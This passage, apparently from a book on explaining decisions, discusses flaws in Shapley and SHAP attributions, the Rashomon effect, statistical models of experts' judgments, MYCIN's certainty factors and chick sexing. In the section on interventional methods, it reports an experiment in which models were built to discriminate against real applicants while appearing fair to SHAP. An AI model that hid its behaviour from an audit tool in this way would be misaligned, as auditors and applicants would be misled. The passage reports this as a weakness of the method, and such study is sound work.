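When factors are correlated, there is a further choice between conditional and interventional methods. Suppose a model uses income and ignores postcode, but people in some postcodes earn more. A conditional method estimates the output expected once the postcode is known, so the postcode gets some of the credit because it is a clue to income. An interventional method changes the postcode and leaves everything else alone, so the postcode gets no credit. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination might want the conditional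 figure, while an applicant who wants to know what the program used needs the interventional one. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the factors are independent.

A drawback of interventional methods is that they feed the model combinations that never occur in real data. Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Slack and others exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but not in the artificial cases that SHAP generates. As a result, the explanations made the models look fair.

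The shares that conditional methods assign depend on which factors the analyst lists. Suppose the bank's file contains two identical copies of the debt figure, and the method counts debt as known once it has either copy. The duplicate does not change the bank's decisions, but under the AND rule, income's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and each copy of debt gets 1/6. Under the OR rule, income's share falls to 1/3. Kumar and colleagues derive the general result.

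*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that the uniqueness theorem loses its meaning for machine learning. Each value function has exactly one set of Shapley values, but the theorem does not determine which value function to use.

### Credit for irrelevant factors

In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva compare Shapley values with a strict logical definition of relevance. A factor is relevant to a decision if it belongs to some minimal set of factors whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other factors take. They show that an irrelevant factor can receive the largest attribution. A companion paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), shows that a relevant factor can receive an attribution of zero.

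Under the OR rule, low debt guarantees approval, so income is irrelevant for an applicant with unsteady income and low debt. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average output is 0.75. It falls to 0.5 for people with unsteady income and rises to 1 for people with low debt. Averaging each factor's contribution over the two orders gives −0.125 for income and +0.375 for debt.

The −0.125 is calculated correctly. Someone who knew only that her income was unsteady would be right to lower their estimate of her chances. But it would be wrong to tell her that her income counted against her in this decision, because the bank would also have approved her with a steady income.

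The critics now attribute the problem to the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that Shapley values themselves are not at fault, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes "corrected SHAP scores" that use a different function. For instance, the value could be 1 when the known factors guarantee approval and 0 otherwise. This correctly gives this applicant's income a score of 0 and her debt a score of 1. But an applicant with both factors still gets 0.5 for each, whether the rule is AND or OR, so this correction does not help anyone tell the two rules apart.

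### Predicting the effect of a change

A factor can have a positive attribution even when increasing it would lower the score, so a loan applicant who sees a positive attribution for income may be wrong to infer that earning more would raise her score. Kumar and colleagues give an example with one factor x, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score 2 − (x − 1)². The average score is 0, and someone with x = 1 scores 2, so x gets an attribution of +2. But 2 is the highest possible score, and any increase in x would lower it.

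Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Suppose a user sees only the attribution for income and has to decide whether a small rise in income would raise or lower the score. The user has one worst-case success rate for models in which the score rises and another for models in which it falls. By the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1, a total the user could also reach by ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for each.

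The result requires that the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline and that, when a model is a sum of separate terms, each factor's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The factor must also vary continuously near the applicant's value, and the baseline must include values outside that neighbourhood. The models must be flexible enough to take any shape near the applicant and compensate elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can. The theorem does not apply to weighted sums, for which the attributions give the right direction.

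The proof relies on this flexibility. For example, two models might both give a score of 0 at the baseline income and 1 at the applicant's income. In the first, the score rises steadily between the two incomes and keeps rising beyond the applicant's. In the second, it rises to 1.2 and is already falling at the applicant's income. Income gets an attribution of 1 in both models because the total change in score is the same.

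The worst-case theorem allows for models chosen to defeat the explanation, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found errors in models that were not. For a simple family of curves with randomly drawn coefficients, they prove that the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked what happened when one factor moved by up to 10% of its range. In almost all of these experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The tabular networks were small, so the methods may perform differently on the largest models in use.

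Their remedy is to state the question precisely and run the model on altered inputs. Checking whether a 5% change in any of ten factors moves the output by more than 1% takes roughly 20,000 runs, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. The check never raises a false alarm and catches over 90% of real effects. An applicant who wants to know about one specific change needs only one run. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend this kind of probing to courts, and it does not require dividing the output among factors.

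### Disagreement in practice

Data scientists often run several attribution methods and get different answers. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed practitioners, 84% of whom said they met such disagreements in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree. This would spare users from having to choose between methods, but agreement does not make an explanation complete. When the AND and OR rules are written as the product formulas above, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give each factor 0.5 under either rule, so they do not distinguish the rules.

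Attributions are more clearly useful for finding errors. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed what the accuracy figure alone could not, that the program relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The exact size of the attribution hardly matters here, because a developer who sees the suspicious word can delete it and run the program again.

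### Correlated factors and equally accurate models

So far the model has been fixed. But a bank usually chooses its model because it predicts repayment well, and many different models may do that equally well. Suppose that income and monthly spending rise and fall together perfectly in the bank's records, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. These three formulas then give every past applicant the same score:

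- 0.6 × income
- 0.6 × spending
- 0.3 × income + 0.3 × spending

The formulas give income very different weights, and the records cannot show which formula is right. For a new applicant with an income of +1 and spending of −1, the formulas give scores of 0.6, −0.6 and 0.

The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models are good, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The effect also occurs when the correlation is weaker. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. When a lender retrains it 20 times on the same data with different random settings, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio first the other half.

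The preprint proves that no ranking of correlated factors can match the model, stay the same after retraining and place every factor above or below every other. If two equally good models rank income and the debt ratio in opposite orders, any fixed ranking must be wrong about one of them. The even split applies to factors that are interchangeable in the data, and a factor that predicts clearly better would come first more often. In the preprint's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings, but no other group appears to have checked this figure.

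Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting factors as tied where their order is unstable. This suits an analyst who wants to know which factors matter in the data. It suits an applicant less, because the bank scored her with one model and the average may not describe it.

The decisions may also depend on which model the bank happened to train. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that a measure of conflicting predictions among models of similar accuracy reached about 50% in some settings. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) found decision programs that behaved identically but had different attributions, and their behaviour diverged when conditions changed.

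One way to deal with this is to report a range for each factor's importance. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) describes a measure by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici of how far that importance varies across all the models that predict about equally well. According to *VAR* (2025), researchers can now list every near-optimal model for some simple types, including decision trees and additive models, but can only sample them for neural networks. In the example with income and spending, the weight on income could be anything from 0 to 0.6. The bank can tell an applicant the exact weight its formula uses, but its records don't support that weight over any other in the range.

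## Statistical models of experts' judgments

A formula may predict an expert's judgments even if the expert cannot state it. Psychologists have fitted such formulas to the judgments of clinicians, loan officers, weather forecasters and many others, using a method called judgment analysis or policy capturing. The results are evidence against a simple contrast between machines that have weights and experts who have none.

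### Judgment analysis

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, set out the method for psychologists who assess patients. Applied to a loan officer, it has four steps:

1. The analyst describes every applicant by the same factors, in numbers or ordered categories, and shows the officer nothing else.
2. The officer rates a large number of applicants, say 100, and rates them again a few days later.
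3. Software finds the decision weights that bring a weighted sum of the factors as close as possible to her ratings. This is ordinary linear regression, with her ratings as the thing to predict.
4. The analyst checks how well the formula reproduces her ratings, ideally on applicants who played no part in the fitting.

Researchers usually measure the formula's success by the correlation between its predictions and the ratings. A correlation is 1 when two sets of figures rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 when they have no linear relation. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in the ratings that the formula accounts for.

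Having judges rate the same cases twice shows how much of a weighted sum's misfit comes from their own inconsistency. Hoffman describes two people who rated the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information. A weighted sum of the information had a correlation of 0.95 with the first judge's ratings and 0.83 with the second's. The correlations between each judge's first and second ratings were only 0.88 and 0.84. After Hoffman allowed for this inconsistency, the weighted sum accounted for practically all the systematic variation in the first judge's ratings, but missed about 18% of it in the second's.

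The fitted weights are harder to interpret than the fit. Suppose that applicants' income and monthly spending have a correlation of 0.71, and that the officer's ratings have a correlation of 0.40 with income and of zero with spending. With everything in standard deviations, regression gives income a weight of 0.80 and spending a weight of −0.57. Hoffman, who works through these figures without the loan story, thought it misleading to give a large weight to a factor that has no correlation with the judgments. He proposed "relative weights" instead:

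relative weight of factor i = βᵢrᵢ / R²

Here βᵢ is the regression weight, rᵢ is the factor's correlation with the judgments, and R is the correlation between the formula's predictions and the judgments. Relative weights add up to 1, which makes it easier to compare judges. In the example they are 1 for income and 0 for spending. But an officer who cares about what applicants have left after their spending could produce these same correlations, and spending would then have a relative weight of 0 even though it is half of her policy.

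Analysts can avoid the problem by inventing applicants whose factors are uncorrelated, but this makes the applicants less realistic. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, reviewed five decades of such research and found that 62% of the laboratory studies and none of the field studies used uncorrelated factors.

### Why Hoffman called the models paramorphic

Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so they have the same chemical formula, but their crystals have different structures. The chemical formula is correct but incomplete, and a formula for someone's judgments can be too.

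He adds that if X and Y are two positive scores, X + Y always equals √(X² + Y² + 2XY), so no series of judgments could show which of the two a person calculates. This did not trouble Hoffman, who thought that a model that predicts well serves its scientific purpose.

One of Hoffman's cases shows that an expert's own description of his judgments can differ from the formula that best fits them. A counselling psychologist rated people's sociability from eight scores on a personality questionnaire. He said he looked for an overall pattern, gave most weight to extreme scores, and read certain scores in pairs. Hoffman built a formula with these features, including two interactions, and estimated its weights from the psychologist's ratings. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the ratings, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum of the original scores. Hoffman suggests that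 people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but he warns against generalising from one person. His formula was also only one way to translate the psychologist's account into mathematics.

### The lens model

Judgment analysis describes an expert's policy but does not evaluate it. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model also includes the outcome the expert is trying to predict, such as whether an applicant will repay. The factors stand between the outcome and the expert's judgment, like a lens. The analyst fits two weighted sums to the same factors, one to predict the outcome and one to predict the judgment.

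In 1964 Ledyard Tucker published the equation that connects the two sides:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

All five quantities are correlations:

- rₐ, achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the actual outcomes.
- Rₑ, environmental predictability, measures how well a weighted sum of the factors can predict the outcomes.
- Rₛ, response consistency, measures how well a weighted sum of the factors can predict the judgments.
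- G, matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two weighted sums. It is high when the expert's weights order the cases much as the best weights would.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the expert knows something valid that the expert's formula misses, such as an interaction or a fact outside the list of factors.

The name "consistency" for Rₛ is slightly misleading. A loan officer who applied an interaction rule without error would still have an Rₛ below 1, because a weighted sum could not reproduce all her judgments.

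Karelaia and Hogarth collected these figures for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 individual judgments. The means were 0.81 for G, 0.79 for Rₑ, 0.80 for Rₛ and 0.05 for C. Putting them into the equation gives:

0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.61 × 0.60 = 0.51 + 0.02 = 0.53

They report a mean achievement of 0.55. The small gap arises because the average of products generally differs from the product of the averages. These figures come from a working paper. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a somewhat different sample of 249 tasks from 86 papers, so its means may differ slightly.

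An Rₛ of 0.80 means that a weighted sum accounts for about 64% of the variation in a typical judge's ratings. So people who could not write down a formula still behave, to a considerable extent, as if they were using one. The remaining variation, about 36%, is a mixture of inconsistency, interactions between factors, and information that the analyst did not record. Rₛ alone does not show how much each contributes.

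Karelaia and Hogarth found that, in the studies that gave people feedback over many trials, people improved most when researchers told them how the factors were actually related to the outcome. They found no evidence that people improved by learning about their own judgment policies, including their own fitted weights.

### Clinicians and the models built from them

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the dispute over whether formulas predict better than experts. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he reviewed about 20 studies and concluded that formulas did better. Dawes, writing 25 years later, found no study in which clinicians had beaten a formula when both used the same recorded information. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) describes a later review by Grove and others of 136 studies in medicine and psychology. The review found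 that formulas were usually at least as accurate as people, though people did better in some studies.

A formula fitted to past outcomes has an advantage because its weights come from the correct answers. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula could beat an expert without being fitted to any outcomes. He used judgments that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, with 11 scores per patient, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum to each psychologist's ratings, then compared the psychologist's ratings and the formula's with the patients' actual diagnoses.

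The average psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average model's had 0.31. Of the models, 86% were more accurate than the psychologists from whom Goldberg had derived them. When he built the models from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than their psychologists.

The reason is that judges are not perfectly consistent. Suppose a tired psychologist rates a profile 6 on Friday but would have rated it 8 on Monday. The patient's illness is the same on both days, so the difference between the ratings carries no information about it. A formula that uses the psychologist's weights leaves out these fluctuations because it gives the same profile the same score every time.

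The lens model equation shows the size of this effect. For Goldberg's average psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. A model of a judge has an Rₛ of 1, so its accuracy is simply G × Rₑ:

| | Matching and consistency | Knowledge outside the formula | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.24 | 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Model | 0.68 × 0.46 × 1 = 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |

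Replacing the psychologist with the model therefore gains about 0.07 from consistency and loses about 0.05 by leaving out valid knowledge. The net gain is small, and it could become a loss if the judge were more consistent or knew more that the formula missed.

When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, their individual fluctuations largely cancelled out, while the knowledge they shared remained. The averaged ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for a model of those averaged ratings. Where an organisation can afford several experts, averaging their opinions may improve accuracy more than modelling one of them.

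A statistical model of an expert also reproduces the expert's systematic mistakes. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who pointed out that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a formula derived from their judgments will weight it wrongly too. If a loan officer marks applicants down for living in a certain district, her model will do the same every time.

### How large the models' advantage is

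Across the tasks Karelaia and Hogarth analyzed, the models had a mean accuracy of 0.64 and the judges 0.55. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy from the lens model statistics and note that a real test would require new cases. The tasks include many artificial ones in which students learned to predict numbers that the experimenters generated.

Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies that gave people feedback or a chance to learn because, they argued, most experts rarely find out how accurate they were. In the remaining 52 tasks, the models' average advantage was 0.07. It was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts. The confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so experts may be no less accurate than the models. In the four tasks that involved forecasting temperature and rainfall, the models and the forecasters did equally well.

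An earlier analysis, *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013), produced a much larger figure. It corrected the results of 31 studies for measurement error and similar flaws, which tend to make correlations look too low. The correction raised the judges' achievement from 0.39 to 0.45 and the models' advantage from 0.07 to 0.23. This supports the use of models, but the 0.23 appears to overstate their advantage because it is the difference between the models' corrected accuracy of 0.62 and the judges' uncorrected 0.39. Using corrected figures for both gives about 0.17.

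The result can also depend on how the analyst scales the factors. In Robert Libby's bankruptcy study, which Dawes describes, 43 loan officers used the five financial ratios they had asked for to judge which of 60 firms would fail within three years. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and the models of them 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When he rescaled the ratios and refitted the models to the same judgments, 72% of the models beat their officers.

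### Equal weights and random weights

Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested whether a model of an expert predicts well because the expert's weights contain valuable knowledge. They replaced the experts' weights with random ones. They put all the factors on a common scale and fixed only the direction of each, so that a better test score always counted in an applicant's favour. They drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each task. They also tried giving every factor the same weight. The table shows the correlations with the actual outcomes; the last column is for regression weights fitted to outcomes and tested on new cases.

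| What people predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
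| Values of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Overall, random weights did about as well as the experts' weights, and equal weights did better than the experts' weights in every task. In the fourth row, an equal-weighted sum of students' test scores, grade averages and a measure of their college's selectivity had a correlation of 0.48 with later faculty ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgments. The 0.19 is based on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee kept changing its rating scale, so the exact gap is uncertain.

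Equal weights also beat regression weights in three of the four rows that allow a comparison. Regression estimates its weights from a limited number of cases, so the weights partly fit the peculiarities of those cases. Dawes says that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per factor to outperform equal weights on new cases.

Random weights work because the results of a weighted sum depend little on its exact weights. For example, the formula X + 2Y gives Y twice the weight of X, and 2X + Y does the reverse, yet their results have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated, and 0.93 when X and Y have a correlation of 0.5. If each weight has the right sign and the factors are positively correlated, most sets of weights rank people in much the same order.

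If very different weights produce nearly the same judgments, an analyst cannot determine an expert's weights very precisely from the expert's judgments, especially when those judgments are a little erratic. This weakens the case for reading fitted weights as an explanation. An analyst can say with some confidence that a loan officer counts debt against applicants, but with far less confidence that debt counts one and a half times as much as savings.

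Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson showed people ellipses that varied in size, eccentricity and grayness, and asked them to estimate a value for each (last row of the table). The true value was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are the three measurements. Every term in this rule is an interaction, yet an equal-weighted sum of the three measurements had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. Increasing any measurement always raised the value, and a sum generally approximates such rules well. A close fit by a weighted sum is therefore weak evidence that an expert, or a machine, is adding things up.

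Dawes thinks that people are good at choosing and perceiving the relevant factors but bad at combining them. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. They coded nine features of each slide and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival. In this case their skill was in what they saw under the microscope, and a formula could use it only because they had recorded it. By Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures, a model of their overall ratings was no more accurate than the pathologists themselves.

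The city of Denver divided the work in a similar way when it chose a new police bullet in the 1970s. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those points. The policymakers could not agree on how much weight to give each point, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights, although these did not describe how anyone in Denver had been thinking. The city council accepted the resulting choice, a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them seriously.

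### Other models that fit the same judgments

Goldberg's psychologists believed that they were reading patterns in the profiles, and the textbook view of the test supported them. The success of the weighted sums seemed to show that they were wrong. Yoav Ganzach reanalyzed the same data from Meehl in *Nonlinear Models of Clinical Judgment* (1995). He found that formulas that also took account of how widely the scores within a profile were scattered described the judgments better than a plain weighted sum did. The psychologists may therefore have been partly right, and their small but positive value for C in Goldberg's own analysis also suggests this.

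In *Fast and Frugal versus Regression Models of Human Judgement* (2001), Mandeep Dhami and Clare Harries compared two models of doctors' prescribing decisions. One was a regression. The other was a simple rule that checks factors one at a time and stops at the first that settles the matter, much like the officer whose choices the weights 4, 2 and 1 reproduced. The two models fitted the decisions equally well, so the data did not favour either. Dhami and Harries preferred the sequential rule on other, sensible grounds, because it is psychologically more plausible and easier to explain to doctors.

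Both kinds of model usually assume that a person has one policy for all cases. Karelaia and Hogarth concede that the standard method, which estimates a single set of weights for each person, cannot detect when someone switches between signs, as Hammond saw clinicians do. If a doctor relies on a blood test for some patients and on symptoms for others, the method will assign moderate weights to both, which do not describe how she treats either group.

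### Information that the expert has and the formula lacks

Experts outside the laboratory also see things that nobody has written down. A loan officer may meet the applicant, and a doctor can watch a patient walk into the room. In the lens model, valid information of this kind contributes to C. Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean C of 0.13 in tasks where people had to find or assess the factors themselves, and 0.03 in tasks where the experimenter supplied the values.

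The same difference appears between experts and novices, with a mean C of 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Putting each group's means into the equation gives a rough idea of what a model would gain and lose by replacing them:

| | Gain from perfect consistency | Loss of knowledge outside the formula | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Novices | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

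The net gains are close to the 0.03 and 0.12 that Kaufmann and Wittmann found in a partly overlapping set of studies. Models of experts gain little because the knowledge they lose offsets much of what they gain from consistency. This fits the idea that experts know more than their formula contains, though C alone cannot distinguish a skilled reading of patterns from simply knowing a fact missing from the file.

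Information outside the file can influence experts without making them more accurate, and they may be unable to name it. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan developed a way to search for such influences. They trained an algorithm to predict judges' decisions about which arrested people to jail before trial, using only the pixels of the defendants' mug shots. The face alone accounted for up to half of the variation they could predict, though much of what judges do remained unpredictable.

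The algorithm's predictions did not show which features of the faces mattered, so the researchers used a second program to generate artificial faces and alter them until the predicted chance of jail changed. They showed people pairs of these faces and asked what differed. The answers suggested two features, how well groomed a person looked and how full the face was. When other people rated real mug shots on these features, defendants who looked better groomed or fuller in the face were less likely to go to jail. Race and other demographic facts did not explain the pattern, nor did the facial features psychologists had already studied.

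An analyst could now add grooming to the list of factors and estimate its weight in judges' decisions, even if no judge has ever mentioned it. The weight would still be paramorphic, because a judge might react to grooming itself or to something in the courtroom that tends to go with it, such as a defendant's clothes or manner, and the photographs do not show which.

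## What people can say about their own judgments

A formula fitted to an expert's judgments shows which factors affect them, but not how much of this the expert knows. Researchers can test this by having experts write down how they decide, then checking whether a computer or a beginner can reach the same decisions from what they wrote. They can also ask people how much each factor counted and compare their answers with the fitted weights.

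The results seem to conflict. Infectious disease specialists supplied enough rules for a computer program to prescribe antibiotics about as well as specialists did, but British family doctors overrated the importance of some of the facts they used. Members of the public choosing between homes reported their weights far more accurately than decision scientists expected.

### Writing expertise down as rules

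In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. The group worked with specialists and turned what they said into rules a computer could apply. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum with naming this kind of work "knowledge engineering".

*Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) includes a rule for when the laboratory has not yet identified an organism with certainty. If the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard dye test), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.

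The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that measures how strongly the evidence counts for or against a conclusion. The specialists had used phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to", and the program needed numbers so that it could combine several pieces of evidence. If two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors X and Y, the result is:

X + Y(1 − X)

If a second rule also points to the Enterobacteriaceae, with a certainty factor of 0.5, the combined figure is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. If the second rule instead counts against the conclusion, at −0.5, the program adds the two numbers and divides by 1 minus the smaller of their absolute values, which gives 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Doubt about the facts also lowers the figure, because the program multiplies a rule's certainty factor by the certainty of its least certain condition. If a doctor is only 0.6 certain that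 the organism is aerobic and sure of everything else, the first rule contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

Certainty factors differ from the decision weights in the loan formula. The 0.8 applies to a combination of facts, so under this rule a rod shape contributes nothing unless the other conditions also hold. A rule with several conditions therefore represents an interaction among them. How much a whole rule contributes also depends on the other evidence. The second rule adds 0.5 if it is the only one that applies, but 0.1 if the first has already applied.

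The specialists could supply such numbers, but it is not clear what the numbers measured. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the group's own account of the method, reports that most of the numbers mixed probability with costs and benefits. One rule suggests treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas*, although several other organisms can infect burns. The specialists gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A reader also cannot tell whether a factor of 0.2 means that the evidence raised the probability by 20% or that the person who wrote the rule was only 20% sure of it.

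The philosopher Patrick Suppes asked the group whether it was modelling how expert physicians think or how they ought to think. The group answered that it was doing neither and wanted a program that made good decisions.

### Testing MYCIN's prescriptions

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested whether it did. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, before anyone had identified the organism. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

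| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most raters accepted the prescription | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Average of five Stanford specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Junior hospital doctor | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
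| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

The study shows that written rules can match specialists on a hard task, at least on ten cases. MYCIN's lead over the highest-rated specialist was two ratings out of 80, which is too small to show that the program was better. Everyone's ratings were low because the raters disagreed with one another. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the raters prescribed penicillin, but the other four raters wanted a second drug as well and called MYCIN's prescription unacceptable.

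Part of MYCIN's knowledge came from published case reports and from hundreds of records at three hospitals, so its success is not entirely due to what specialists could put into words. It also started from a summary that a doctor had written. In one case, headaches and other neurological symptoms for a week before admission were a subtle clue to tuberculosis. MYCIN used this clue correctly, but a person had to find out about the symptoms and record them.

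The exact certainty factors in MYCIN mattered little. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the same ten cases after rounding every number in the rules to a coarser scale. With only four values available (0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1), the recommended treatment changed in one case. With three values (0, 0.5 and 1), the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases but the treatment in only three. The group thought one reason was that a single drug often covers many organisms. Even so, the result resembles Dawes's finding that random weights predict about as well as an expert's. The specialists' main contribution to MYCIN was identifying which facts to look for and which conclusions those facts supported.

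### Why writing the rules took so long

MYCIN had 200 rules in its original version and almost 500 by 1978. The specialists could state individual rules, but no overall plan for arranging them emerged, so the group had to run the program on cases to find what was missing.

The numbers caused a separate difficulty, which the group argued about in messages in 1976. Victor Yu, who was writing the rules for meningitis, often could not decide what certainty factor to give a rule, because the effect of each factor depended on all the others. The program treated anything at or below 0.2 as unknown, and Yu had many small clues, each worth perhaps 0.1. The formula combines two of these into 0.19, which is still below the cutoff, and three into 0.27, which can trigger further rules. Yu adjusted his numbers until he had a scale that worked with the cutoff, then kept to it. If the program later got a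 case wrong, he looked for missing information instead of changing the numbers.

Clancey objected that nobody could give a fact a weight "independent of the entire context". The weights of several small clues might add up to support a fungal infection, yet a doctor who saw all those clues in one patient might find the combination absurd and ask why someone had prescribed a particular drug. Clancey wanted rules that described whole situations. Yu replied that this would take far more rules, and that he could not be sure of covering every case. Accounting for interactions would again require more work, in this case more of an expert's time.

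Another member, Jan Aikins, worried that a doctor in Boston might be unable to add a rule without disrupting the others. She also passed on a Stanford professor's warning that East Coast specialists would probably disagree with the numbers. Ordinary words also caused problems, such as "adequate" in a question about an earlier dose of a drug. The program treated the answer as if the doctor giving it and the expert who wrote the rule meant the same thing by the word.

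People who built such programs called this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Better mathematics removed some problems with the numbers. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe recommend a method based on probability theory that links facts and conclusions in a network. But someone still has to get the links and probabilities from experts or data.

### What chick sexers could not say

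MYCIN's specialists had names for the things they looked at, but some experts seem to lack even those. People who sort day-old chicks by sex are a common example. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that in many cases they claim to have no idea how they decide; they look at a chick's rear end and see that it is male or female.

Hatcheries that produce egg-laying hens want to remove the males before paying to feed them, but the comb that marks a rooster appears only after a month. A professional sorts about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for about half a second. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to find out what professionals see. Biederman had studied a published figure of chick genitals on and off for almost twenty years without finding the difference between males and females.

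Researchers watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in each of a set of pictures. Once they knew where to look, they found a simple difference in a bump about the size of a pinhead, which is convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

To test the rule, the researchers showed 18 pictures to people with no experience, who got 60.5% right, slightly better than guessing. Some of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bump and what shape to look for, and got 84% right on a second attempt. People who saw the pictures twice without the sheet did not improve. Five professionals got 72% right.

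The instructed beginners also tended to make mistakes on the same pictures as the professionals. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 after it. This suggests that the shape of the bump matters to professionals as well, although misleading photographs could have fooled both groups. In one picture of a female, the camera angle made a concave bump look convex, and all five professionals called it male.

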